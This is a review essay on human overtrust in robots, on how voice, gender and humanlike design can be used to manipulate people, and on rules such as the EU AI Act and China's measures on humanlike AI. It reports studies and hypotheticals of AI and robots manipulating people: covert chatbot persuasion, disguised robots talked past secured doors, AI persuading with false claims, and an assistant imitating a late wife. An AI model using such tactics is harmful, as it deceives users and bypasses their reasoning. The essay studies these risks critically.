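In *Overtrusting robots*, Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues distinguish overtrust from complacency, in which people stop watching a system. Participants in the safari study seem to have shown both. Ullrich and colleagues acknowledge that the test was somewhat unfair, because three weeks without a failure is a decent reason to trust a machine. The participants' mistake was to rely on that record instead of making checks that required only a dull drive. They might have checked more often if a real cat had been at home.

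### Why people follow

No single cause explains all of these results. Stress might have narrowed people's attention in the smoke, but it isn't necessary for people to follow a robot that is wrong. Holbrook and colleagues say their task wasn't particularly stressful, and nothing was urgent in the Hertfordshire house.

Uncertainty is a better explanation for the drone experiments. In Experiment 1, people who switched had an average initial confidence of 49 out of 100, compared with 66 for those who kept their answer, and Experiment 2 was similar. Uncertainty also fits the finding that adults ignore a group of robots when judging the length of a line but follow them when there is no obvious answer. It doesn't explain the orange juice result very well, since few people can have believed that the juice was good for the plant.

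Uncertainty makes people open to advice, but to switch more than half the time, they must also think the adviser is at least as good as they are. In Experiment 2, participants rated the robot's ability at the task 3.78 out of 5 and their own 2.85, and those who rated the robot further above themselves switched more. They gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have rated the robot highly to justify having listened to it. One of Salem's participants said, "I would expect of a robot to always give me the right answer".

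However, assumed competence can't explain why people obeyed a home robot that they rated as unreliable. Politeness or a sense of duty to the experimenter seems more likely. If politeness also explained the drone results, people should have switched less at home, with the robot on their own screen, than in the laboratory, but they switched more (67% compared with 58%). The two samples differed in age and in other ways, so this only suggests that the two kinds of deference have different causes. People may take advice because they think the machine knows better, and carry out a request because refusing is awkward or because they assume somebody has approved the request.

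Human likeness looks like a minor cause so far, but it might still have an indirect effect through attention. On a second route through the library, the parcel robot stopped beside an emergency exit. Six of the 14 individuals or groups with a beeping robot noticed the door, but none of the six with a talking robot did. Washburn and colleagues conclude that a more engaging robot keeps people from noticing their surroundings. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.11), but it is worth testing with a larger sample, because a talking evacuation robot might stop people from seeing the exit.

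Researchers could fairly easily separate politeness from assumed competence by repeating the Hertfordshire study and letting some visitors believe that no one, including the robot, would find out whether they had poured the juice. If far fewer of these visitors poured it, most of the original compliance came from politeness.

### What has reduced overtrust

A useful remedy makes people less likely to follow a robot when it is wrong without making them ignore it when it is right. Most experiments test only whether people follow a wrong robot less often, and even on that measure the results are poor.

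Warnings in advance have mostly failed. In the smoke experiment, most people followed the robot even after it had made mistakes or an experimenter had said it was broken. People still switched most of the time after the drone robot admitted it could be wrong, although there was no comparison group without the admission. Ullrich and colleagues showed some participants bad customer reviews of the feeding robot or a video of it doing its job badly. Both lowered trust at first, but neither significantly changed how often people checked. Fewer cats died after the bad video than after the good one (52% and 64%), and with 110 people the study could have missed a real benefit of that size.

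Errors that people see at the moment of decision are more likely to stop them from following a robot. Robinette and colleagues, quoted in the Christian Science Monitor, said that only mistakes during the emergency persuaded participants not to follow. In the library, people immediately lost confidence in the robot that bumped into a door. But designers can't rely on people noticing errors, because the most dangerous ones look like normal operation.

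Another approach is to make people think before they hear the advice. Holbrook and colleagues cite work by Buçinca and others, which found that this "cognitive forcing" reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task about healthy eating. They propose having people deliberate before they get advice, or giving advice only when someone asks for it. Their own results suggest that deliberating first may not be enough, because participants had already chosen an answer and rated their confidence before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it.

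A robot could also signal how sure it is. Swedish students agreed less often with the robot Furhat when it hesitated, which suggests that people respond to such signals. Robinette told R&D World that robots need to recognise their own errors and tell people when not to trust them. This would help only with errors the robot can detect. If its map of a building were wrong, for example, it would point to the wrong exit without signalling any doubt.

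Regaining trust after a mistake is much easier than preventing overtrust. In simulated evacuations that Wagner describes, a robot that had taken a roundabout route apologised, promised to do better or gave a reason such as "This exit is closer." In his chart, trust ranges from about 23% for early messages to 70% for those given just before people chose an exit. The messages did not make the robot any better at finding its way. A robot that runs on a language model could produce such apologies and reasons for any situation, so researchers should test whether people can tell its good reasons from its bad ones.

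Some proposals remain untested. Ullrich and colleagues suggest building in harmless faults at regular intervals, such as a coffee machine sometimes overfilling the cup, so that people keep monitoring the machine. They admit that this would annoy users and damage the manufacturer's reputation. They also suggest subtler signs of imperfection, such as clumsy grammar, but note that quirks can make a machine seem more human and likeable. Penn State's *CAREER* project aims to develop evacuation robots that help people judge how far to trust them when there is no time to explain.

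## How gendered and humanlike design could be used to manipulate people

The evacuation and drone experiments simulated accidental failures. But if people will follow a faulty robot, a company could profit from building a robot that gives self-serving advice, and a criminal could profit from taking control of one. Either might choose a voice or face that a particular user responds to, make the robot appear to have a trusted role, get users attached to it, or make it so pleasant that people stop worrying about privacy.

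### When a voice or body manipulates people

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, defines persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and manipulation as changing their minds by deceiving them. Influence that bypasses reasoning also counts as manipulation, even if nobody says anything false. Whether influence is manipulative depends on how it works, not on whether it does any good. An assistant that imitates a widower's late wife to get him to take his medicine is manipulating him, even if the medicine helps. An honest sales pitch for a car is still persuasion, even if the buyer later regrets the purchase.

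Design becomes deceptive when it implies something false, for example when a robot that collects data for advertisers wears a nurse's uniform. A machine's voice or body is rarely a reason to believe what it says, but these features aren't always manipulative. A talking machine needs some kind of voice, and a clear voice or a pointing arm can make it easier to understand.

Some cues imply nothing false but still change what people do, and these are harder to classify. Suppose an insurer finds that one customer buys more cover when the assistant sounds like a woman of his own age, so it gives him that voice. The voice tells him nothing about the policy, so if it makes him buy more, it bypasses his reasoning. A rough test is whether the voice would still work if the insurer told him why it was chosen. The test isn't perfect, because people know why advertisers hire attractive actors and may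 buy the product anyway.

### Looking as if it belongs

Some evidence about disguises comes from *Piggybacking Robots*, in which Booth, Tompkin and colleagues (2017) put a small wheeled robot outside card-access doors at two Harvard student residences and had it ask passers-by to let it in. Signs at the doors discouraged students from letting others follow them inside, and an email had warned them about thieves less than a week earlier. The robot had no face or arms. A hidden operator controlled it and made it speak in a synthetic, male-sounding voice.

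Of the 16 people who met the robot alone, 3 let it in (19%). The researchers then gave it a box of cookies and the branding of an invented food-delivery company, and 16 of 21 people let it in (76%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 31 to 84 percentage points, so the effect was probably large even though the groups were small.

The robot's appearance may not fully explain the result, because the disguised robot also said that it was making a delivery. This gave people a reason to open the door, and the study can't separate its effect from that of the branding. The study is therefore good evidence that a false story works, but weaker evidence about appearance.

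Groups usually let the robot in even without a disguise. Ten of 14 groups admitted the plain robot, and 8 of 10 admitted the disguised one. Booth and colleagues suggest that people felt reassured by having others around them. Some may also have had little interest in the robot's purpose, like the student who let it in only to share a video on Snapchat.

In 15 of the 72 encounters, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, yet people helped it in 13 of those 15. The interviews may exaggerate how many people helped despite suspecting a bomb, because the researchers asked people who had helped what concerns they had, but asked people who had refused why they refused. Asking about concerns invites people to list dangers, including ones they hadn't thought of at the door.

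The experiment also didn't compare the robot with a human stranger. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report from around 2000 in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts. Airports and student housing are very different, but a person carrying a box of cookies might well have gotten in more often than the robot.

A study in Ghent found a similar pattern with Pepper. In *Security Risks of Social Robots Used to Persuade and Manipulate*, Wolfert, Deschuyteneer and colleagues (2020) had Pepper ask staff to hold open a secured door, although the staff had strict instructions to let nobody in. They let it through in 40% of 20 encounters, and in all of about a dozen encounters when it carried a pizza around lunchtime. The pizza also filled Pepper's hands, giving it an obvious reason to need help. Pepper looks far more human than the Harvard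 robot, but a delivery role made both much more successful.

Designers can also make a robot look like a particular person. Aroyo's *Bringing Human Robot Interaction towards Trust and Social Engineering* describes an experiment with an android that looked almost identical to Hiroshi Ishiguro, a famous Japanese roboticist. The android introduced itself as Ishiguro and gave lessons to 16 people in Japan, who thought their task was to evaluate its teaching. It then asked them to do increasingly improper things, such as take a photo in a room where signs forbade it, delete recordings and shred confidential documents.

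Participants scored about 75% for obedience on the seven requests they considered socially inappropriate, and about 90% on the others. A participant got full marks for obeying immediately and fewer if the android had to ask again. Afterwards, participants rated the android's integrity lower than before but reported more rapport with it.

Aroyo suggests that the professor's authority may have played a major role. But everyone met the same android, so we can't tell whether people would have obeyed one with an unfamiliar face less. In the file-renaming experiments, the robot's body made no detectable difference to obedience. Participants may have obeyed the android because it was the teacher, or because they assumed the university had approved its requests.

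### A friendly robot that wants something

In security, "social engineering" means tricking people into giving up information or access. In *Trust and Social Engineering in Human Robot Interaction*, Aroyo, Rea and colleagues (2018) used iCub, a humanoid robot with a childlike face, in an experiment based on a well-known model of social engineering. In that model, an attacker researches a target, wins their trust and then exploits it.

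Sixty-one Italian adults each chatted for a few minutes with iCub, which asked about their job, family, pets and other personal details. Many of its questions resembled those that banks and websites use to check identity. Participants then had 20 minutes to find five hidden eggs and win €7.50, and iCub gave reliable hints when they asked. If they found all five, iCub told them about a sixth. They could keep the money or risk all of it to try to double it by finding the sixth egg, and iCub encouraged them to try.

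The results seem to show that the iCub robot was very persuasive. Ninety-two percent of participants answered every personal question. All 37 who found the five eggs accepted the gamble, and 62% of them said iCub had influenced their decision.

iCub asked the questions before the game started, so trust built during the game can't explain why people answered them. Participants rated the questions as unintrusive (2.4 out of 7) and said they would have given a person the same answers (6.6 out of 7), so a friendly researcher might have learned just as much. But five participants said they were more open with iCub because a machine has no hidden motives or prejudices. That assumption is dangerous because the people who control a robot or record its conversations may have both.

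The gamble was slightly unfavourable. Only 16 of the 37 found the last egg, so the gamble was worth €15 × 16/37 ≈ €6.49 on average, about a euro less than the money they already had. But participants didn't know these odds, and they had just found five eggs in a row. They seem to have needed little encouragement, as they accepted on average about a second before iCub finished speaking, though they could have read the rest of its words on a screen. The researchers would have needed another group that got the same offer from a person or a plain screen to find out how much iCub mattered.

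More worryingly, rapport with iCub rose significantly only among the 21 participants who gambled and lost. Aroyo suggests that they felt empathy for it, as they might for a child who had lost a game with them. On average, participants guessed that iCub was about 12 years old. If this result holds up in larger studies, a childlike design could protect a robot from blame for bad advice.

There is little evidence on privacy outside this experiment. Wolfert and colleagues obtained about one piece of personal information per minute from five people who chatted with Pepper. In the University of Kansas survey, people who enjoyed using a voice assistant more tended to see less security risk, but this is only a correlation.

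Not every persuasion technique that works between people works for robots. *Would You Help Me Voluntarily for the Next Two Years?* (Büttner, Gutzmann and colleagues, 2023) tested the "door-in-the-face" technique, in which someone makes an extreme request, expecting a refusal, and then a smaller one. A scripted humanoid asked 102 passers-by in a German town to volunteer with international students. When it asked for two hours a week for two years and then for a single event, 42% agreed to one or the other. When it asked only for the single event, 51% agreed. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so the technique showed no benefit.

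Surprisingly, about a quarter of those who heard the extreme request agreed to it. They only had to say whether they would help in principle, and some may not have taken a promise to a robot seriously. Büttner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the reverse technique, starting with a small request, worked well for a robot. It is therefore still unclear which techniques carry over from people to robots.

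### A voice like the listener's own

Choosing between a male and a female voice seems a poor way to manipulate people, because the political phone calls showed no significant overall difference between the two. Matching a voice more closely to the individual may be more effective. The University of Cincinnati describes work by Kimberly Hyun and her team on timbre, the quality that distinguishes two voices even at the same pitch and volume.

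Hyun's team analysed more than 7,000 pitches from the television programme *Shark Tank*, in which entrepreneurs ask investors for money, and found that similar-sounding voices were more persuasive. In over 2,000 campaigns on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, voices closer to the average of the target population raised more money. In four experiments with advertisements, people put more trust in speakers who sounded similar or familiar.

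The experiments matter most, because the *Shark Tank* and Kickstarter results are only correlations. Investors may back entrepreneurs who sound like them because they share a region, class or accent. The university puts the Kickstarter benefit at hundreds of dollars per contributor, which is hard to believe as a typical effect, since most people pledge less than that in total. The university also gives no effect sizes for the experiments and doesn't mention any test of AI-generated voices.

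Even a modest effect would raise a difficult problem, because software can copy a voice from a few seconds of audio and a voice assistant picks up far more than that from its user. An assistant could gradually make its voice more like the user's, and the user might never notice. This would imply nothing false, whereas imitating someone's sister to ask for money is plainly deceptive.

### How much the words matter

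Machines can be very persuasive without a voice or body. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), the latest version of a paper discussed earlier, compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 text conversations. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, 43 of whom returned after training against the AI that had beaten them. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. In the first two studies, AI moved agreement by about 14 points more than a chat about something unrelated.

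| Persuader | Words per reply | Seconds to reply | Persuasion compared with unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | −6.0 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | −4.1 points |
| AI limited to human length and speed | 55 | 92 | −4.2 points |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

Slowing the AI down removed its whole advantage over the coached debaters and cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness.

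People also rated the slower AI as more humanlike, by 7.5 points out of 100, yet it persuaded them less. It gave them less information too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human likeness, but seeming more human didn't make up for the missing information.

This suggests that giving an AI a voice might even weaken its advantage over human experts. At about 150 words a minute, the AI would take about two minutes to speak a 294-word reply. The debaters typed only about 34 words a minute, but they could also speak at 150. If the AI's advantage depends on the number of claims it makes, a spoken debate would be much closer.

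Hackenburg and colleagues also tested real donations by letting people give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. Compared with an unrelated chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. In the Boston museum, men's extra donations to the female-presenting robot came to about 16% of the money available. This is close to the AI's 15-pence lead over the canvassers, but the Boston difference wasn't statistically significant.

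An AI can manipulate people through text alone by giving them false reasons. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could barely tell when a persuader was making false claims.

The effects also faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the AI had no detectable effect on a new donation.

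#### Hidden and open persuasion

In these experiments, people had agreed to talk with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when a chatbot argues covertly during ordinary use. They built a chatbot that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

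The chatbot's purpose was hidden, although its arguments were open to inspection, so this is closer to manipulation than an open debate would be. The chatbot moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points. On a broader measure of opinion, the effects were 0.034 and 0.36 standard deviations, respectively.

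The covert version failed partly because its message rarely came up. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics, 40% of participants in that group never encountered it. Those who did shifted their views by only about 0.07 standard deviations, so lack of exposure isn't the whole explanation; a passing mention is also much less persuasive than a full conversation.

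Users also rated the covert version as slightly more biased and more intent on persuading them, and were less willing to keep using it. A company that pushed users harder would probably persuade more people but also lose more customers.

### Do bodies and voices add to the risk?

The sizes of the effects suggest that, for opinions on public issues, the content of a conversation matters far more than who or what seems to be speaking. Text alone can move people by more than ten points, while changing a voice's gender does almost nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text in political messages. But their own experiments had no voices or bodies, so they show that persuasion doesn't require a body but don't test whether one would add to the effect.

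The opposing view is that humanlike bodies and voices matter most for people the large experiments barely cover, such as children and older or lonely adults, and when use lasts years instead of minutes. Someone who depends on a care robot for company may not want to upset it, and may have nobody else to ask whether its advice is good. An artificial companion could also repeat a message before its effect fades.

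The evidence that robots could be used to manipulate people is strongest for children. Children went along with a group of robots that adults resisted, and Wolfert and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which children aged four to six readily told a robot secrets they had been instructed to keep. But young children are bad at keeping secrets from people too, so this doesn't show that they tell robots more than they would tell a person.

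There is much less evidence about lonely adults. *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI* (2026) cites a four-week randomised trial that compared a text chatbot with two voice versions. Whether people typed or talked made no significant difference to their loneliness or to how much they socialised with others. That is mildly reassuring about attachment, but the trial didn't test whether lonely people are easier to manipulate, and the chatbots had no visible body. There seems to be no evidence on older users who live with a robot.

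The covert chatbot provides a little evidence about trust over time. People who already trusted it moved by 0.060 standard deviations, and the others moved by 0.021. We would expect a difference in this direction if trust made people easier to influence, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). Velez and colleagues also paid their participants to use the chatbot, which is very different from becoming fond of a companion.

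A robot's body might aid manipulation most by getting people's attention. Simon argues that reaching people is harder than persuading them. The covert chatbot had this problem because it had to wait for users to raise a suitable subject. A robot in a care home could roll up to a resident and start the conversation. Residents might find that irritating, and people in Ghent ignored Pepper in 40% of encounters, but a resident who can't easily leave the room has fewer ways to avoid the robot.

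### What researchers have tested on robots that run on language models

Almost none of this evidence comes from robots that converse on their own. Operators controlled the robots at Harvard and in Ghent. Operators also chose what iCub said in its opening chat and what the android professor said. The evidence on language models comes from text, with a few exceptions such as the political phone calls.

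*A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports another test of spoken persuasion. A language model that talked to people changed their opinions significantly more than a control conversation did (p = 0.002). But the audio group had only 24 people, who could also read a transcript while they talked, so the result is weak evidence of what the voice added.

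Vonschallen, Finsler and colleagues (2025) noted in *Exploring persuasive Interactions with generative social Robots* that no earlier research had measured whether such robots change people's decisions. They connected the robot Pepper to a version of GPT-4 and asked 12 people to divide money between charities, school lessons between subjects, and a meal between ingredients. Pepper then argued for whichever option the person had given the least, and the person could revise their choices.

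In a pilot study of the robot Pepper, participants responded well to polite, reasoned suggestions and expressive gestures, but wanted arguments better tailored to them. For some participants, Pepper wore a formal jacket and glasses, chosen to suggest competence. Each of the three versions was tested with four people, too few to show whether the clothes mattered or even how persuasive the robot was.

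Researchers could use the same tasks to compare one language model presented as text, as a voice and as a robot in the room. Detecting a small difference (d = 0.2) between two of these versions would take about 400 people in each group. The pilot sessions lasted an hour, so a single Pepper robot running eight sessions a day would need ten working weeks for the robot group alone.

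## Design norms and rules for embodied assistants

Governments and standards bodies have already written rules that apply to robots that run on language models, but researchers have barely begun to measure how these robots influence people. Some proposed norms aim to stop machines from misleading or pressuring their users. Others aim to protect people outside the interaction, mainly women, from stereotypes that a machine's design may reinforce. A norm can achieve one of these aims without the other, so experiments on trust are relevant to only part of the argument for it.

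### Female voices by default

The best-known criticism of gendered assistants is *I'd Blush If I Could*, a 2019 report by UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture. Its title was Siri's programmed reply to a sexist insult. In UN News' *Are robots sexist?*, Saniye Gülser Corat, UNESCO's director of gender equality, argues that "hardwired subservience" affects how people speak to female voices and how women respond to requests. Neowin's *UN body raises concerns over digital assistants defaulting to female voices* lists other complaints, including that female voices become the "face" of errors in products designed mostly by men. UNESCO also worried about abuse, and Dezeen's *United Nations criticises voice assistants for promoting gender biases* gives UNESCO's conservative estimate that 5% of interactions with assistants are sexually explicit.

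UNESCO wanted companies to stop making assistants female by default and to explore "genderless" voices, according to MIT Technology Review's *Female voice assistants fuel damaging gender stereotypes, says UN study*. Real Homes' *Female AI voices on smart speakers reinforce gender stereotypes, says study* reports that UNESCO also wanted devices to announce at the start that the user is talking to a machine.

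Companies would probably lose little by changing the default from a female voice, because a voice's gender has had little consistent effect on persuasion or trust. Companies have defended female voices as the most effective, however. The World Economic Forum's *Hey Siri, you're sexist, finds UN report on gendered technology* (2019) quotes a Microsoft spokeswoman as saying that the company researched voices for its assistant Cortana and found that a female one best supported its goals.

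The same evidence weakens the argument that female defaults manipulate users. UNESCO's main argument is about how people treat women after years of giving orders to a female voice, and experiments on trust don't measure that. To test it, researchers would need to randomly assign households assistants with different voices and compare, months later, how family members speak to women. Until someone does this, the best case for UNESCO's norm is that it has little downside and might prevent some harm.

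### Neutral voices and user choice

One proposed alternative is Q, which a group including Copenhagen Pride and the creative agency Virtue released in 2019 as a "genderless" voice. Its makers recorded people of several gender identities, adjusted the pitch to 145–175 Hz, between typical male and female pitches, and had about 4,600 people rate versions of the voice from male to female. Individual listeners may still hear a man or a woman, whatever the average rating.

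The main objection to removing gender cues is that people assign a gender anyway. A humanlike robot without deliberate cues tends to look male, so a company that only removed the eyelashes and the high voice might replace a female default with a male one. Some users also prefer a gendered machine, as Tay and colleagues found for security and healthcare robots. That preference is worth considering, but it doesn't show that a gendered machine would keep those users safer or serve them better.

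Letting users choose the voice avoids some of these problems. Since 2021, Apple has asked users setting up Siri in English to pick a voice instead of giving them a female one by default. People who choose a voice know why the assistant has it, unlike an insurance customer whose assistant selects, without telling him, the voice that sells him the most cover.

Letting users choose an assistant's voice doesn't stop that voice from influencing them, and many may choose the stereotypical female one. A norm that respects each user's preference could therefore leave most assistants sounding like women, which conflicts with the aim of avoiding the stereotype. A company that cares about both aims could let people choose but list the voices in random order and describe them without gendered names.

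### Robots that break stereotypes

Another proposal is to keep gender cues but use them to counter stereotypes. For example, a female-presenting robot might refuse to tolerate insults, or a male-presenting one might do care work.

In *Boosting Robot Credibility and Challenging Gender Norms in Responding to Abusive Behaviour*, Winkle and colleagues (2021) showed Swedish schoolchildren a video in which a female-presenting robot encouraged young people to study robotics and received a sexist insult. Depending on the version, the robot declined to respond, argued back or returned the insult. The researchers found that they could make the robot more credible to girls and reduce gender bias among boys, although the results depended in a complicated way on the genders involved.

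This suggests that a robot doesn't have to be submissive for people to find it credible. But the children only watched a video, so the study provides little evidence about whether boys' attitudes would stay changed or whether anyone would treat a real robot differently. Adults may react less well. In Jackson and colleagues' study, men tended to like a female-presenting robot less after it rebuked someone, though the evidence was weak.

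The effect of breaking a stereotype probably also depends on which stereotype it is. In recent studies, female-presenting machines fared worst in masculine roles, while male-presenting ones were at no clear disadvantage in feminine roles. So a company could probably give a care robot a male voice without losing trust, but people might initially doubt a female-presenting repair robot. If companies followed this norm only where it posed little risk to trust, male-presenting machines would gain new roles and female-presenting ones wouldn't.

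### How human should a robot look?

The UK's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council brought together experts in 2010 to write principles for robotics, which are not law. The fourth is that robots shouldn't be designed deceptively in order to exploit vulnerable users, and that "their machine nature should be transparent". The group didn't object to robot pets that comfort people, but it thought users should always be able to "lift the curtain" and learn what the machine is.

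British Standard BS 8611 is a voluntary guide to ethical robot design, first published in 2016, with a new edition in 2023. It treats deception and overtrust as hazards that designers should assess much as they would physical risks such as crushed fingers, and it advises against unnecessary human likeness.

Aroyo and colleagues go further than the 2010 principle, arguing that a robot can be deceptive through negligence as well as on purpose. They say designers know that users imagine intentions robots don't have, and should actively counteract this. They are responding to people who argue that robots don't deceive anyone because users deceive themselves.

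Experiments don't suggest that making robots look less human would reduce deference much. In the drone and radar experiments, people deferred about as much to a plain machine that talked as to a humanoid, and people also followed a faceless guide robot in the smoke experiment.

The argument for making robots less humanlike is stronger when the concern is attachment. Someone who thinks a robot has feelings may keep paying for it, or obey it to avoid hurting it. But a robot's words can create that belief even if it looks like a box, and language seems to affect trust more than appearance does. A rule against unsupported claims such as "I was lonely while you were out" would probably limit this kind of attachment more than a rule against humanlike faces.

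A more precise norm is that a robot's looks should match its abilities. It shouldn't have eyes if it can't see, or a doctor's coat if it can't assess symptoms. This would prevent some disappointment and deception. But looks can show a robot's purpose much more easily than how well it performs, and they can't show that its map is out of date. The guide robot's arms were good at pointing, and people followed them even though the robot had just got lost.

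### Animal-like and cartoon designs

A robot that resembles an animal may comfort people without imitating a person. Shaun Macdonald and Josh Yip at the University of Glasgow tested such designs in 2026 with Qoobo, a soft cushion with a tail and no head. Robohub reports that 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that added one of five faces and one of five kinds of sound. They ranked the combinations by how clearly the robot expressed emotion, how much empathy they felt and how appropriate the design seemed.

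Volunteers ranked animal-like faces paired with animal-like sounds highly, and anime-style faces just as highly. Faces conveyed emotion better than sounds did. Human sounds were easier to interpret than animal sounds, but volunteers liked them less. Volunteers said it was important to read the robot's emotions correctly, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred.

Some volunteers also thought the robot seemed more intelligent when it used nonsense speech from the video game series *Animal Crossing*. The speech contained no information, so if this finding holds up in larger samples, an animal-like or cartoon robot could violate the norm that a robot's looks and sounds should match its ability.

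The Glasgow study didn't measure whether people trusted the robot or did what it asked. In other research, cute features weakened the influence of a male-presenting hospitality robot, but people still felt goodwill toward the childlike iCub even after they lost money. A cute robot could therefore be less imposing and still be forgiven for bad advice.

Animal-like robots can also mislead people about what they are. In *Co-designing Zoomorphic Robot Concepts for Animal Welfare Education* (2025), children found Qoobo more pet-like than MiRo, a robot animal with moving ears and eyelids, apparently because Qoobo has fur. One child said people "might have to look twice" to realise it was a robot.

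### Telling people that they are talking to a machine

Disclosing that an assistant is a machine has the most support among lawmakers. Disclosure keeps people from mistaking a machine for a person, which matters when a caller claims to be a relative or when someone is deciding whether to share a secret. People also have an interest in knowing what they are talking to, even if it doesn't change what they do.

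Disclosure is a poor remedy for overtrust, though, because knowing that an adviser is a machine doesn't tell people whether its advice is good. The people who followed the guide robot, poured orange juice into a plant or took random advice about drone strikes all knew they were dealing with a machine. Participants in the political phone calls knew it too, and the calls still changed their minds.

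Telling people that a robot is a machine could make some of them less careful, like the participants who confided in iCub because it was a machine. It would have been more useful to tell them who controlled the robot and who could hear the conversation.

### The European Union's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems* (2026). The article's first paragraph requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to make sure people know when they are interacting directly with AI, unless this is obvious. The guidelines, dated July 2026, list voice assistants, humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems this covers.

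Companies don't have to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system when this is obvious. AKOS's *Interaktivni sistemi UI, ki so v neposredni interakciji s fizičnimi osebami*, guidance from Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the example of a dancing robot with visible mechanical parts. The European Commission wants companies to use this exception only when there is almost no doubt. They can't rely on it for a lifelike robotic pet, or if their users include older people or children to whom it is less obvious that the system is AI.

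The guidelines are specific about what counts as disclosure:

- A voice assistant should state at the start that it is AI. A special tone isn't enough by itself, and neither is the word "assistant".
- One clear notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary for older users, health advice and AI companions.
- The system must disclose its nature whenever someone asks about it or seems confused.
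- AI agents, such as those that make bookings or purchases, must also disclose on whose behalf they are acting.

The Commission says Article 50 is meant to help people make informed decisions, avoid overreliance and adjust their trust. The experiments suggest that it will help much more with informed decisions than with overreliance. Disclosing whom an agent works for might do more to prevent overreliance, because several participants in the obedience studies seemed to assume that someone was responsible for the robot. Researchers could test this by comparing different disclosures with none, since the guidelines exempt systems used only for scientific research.

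Companies that break Article 50 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

#### When manipulation is illegal

Article 5 bans some kinds of manipulation. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. One covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Another covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

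The *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* give several examples of prohibited practices that involve voices and bodies. A chatbot might imitate a relative's voice to run a scam, or a companion app might use humanlike emotional cues to make people dependent on it, which could lead to suicidal behaviour. A robot for older people might exploit their situation by forcing them into activities, which could seriously damage their mental health. A practice can be prohibited even if the company didn't intend the harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

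Few gender cues would meet these conditions, because the distortion must be substantial. Matching a voice to one customer is harder to judge, because authorities can consider how tailored manipulation affects that person. Even then, selling the customer a little more insurance than they need probably isn't significant harm. The European Union's *Recital 29* (2024) also protects common and legitimate advertising practices that comply with the law.

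The July 2026 amendments, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), didn't fill this gap. They added two bans on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate material without consent, according to the summary in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The bans have applied since 2 December, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026).

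### China's rules on humanlike AI

China regulates emotional dependence more directly. Its interim measures on humanlike interactive AI took effect on 15 July 2026, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). They apply to services that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction (Latham & Watkins, *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*, 2026). Customer service, work assistants and educational tools are exempt if they don't provide such interaction.

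Companies may not flatter users into dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests. They must tell users that they are talking to AI, remind them about the time after every two hours of continuous use, and let them leave easily. They may not offer children virtual relatives or partners. They must give older users guidance on healthy use and prominent warnings about risks.

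An earlier draft banned services that simulate the relatives of older users, according to Mayer Brown (2026). The final measures don't contain this ban, and Article 6 in the law firm City-Yuwa's full translation encourages companies to develop AI companionship for older people. An assistant that imitates a widower's late wife to get him to take his medicine would have broken the draft rule. Under the final measures, the company could argue that taking the medicine is neither unreasonable nor harmful, even though the method is manipulative.

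The fines are small by European standards. A company can be fined up to 200,000 yuan (about US$30,000) when a violation endangers someone's life or health and causes harm. But the authorities can also order the company to stop providing the service, which could cost it far more.

The measures don't single out robots with bodies, which Chinese officials are addressing partly through technical standards. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), an analysis by the law firm Han Kun, describes a 2026 standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI that covers physical safety and responsibility. It also describes draft rules for digital humans, which are animated characters that look or sound like people.

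### State laws in the United States

New York and California passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law, which took effect on 5 November 2025, requires companies to tell users at the start of an interaction, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not communicating with a human. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts.

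California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Companies must disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind that user at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

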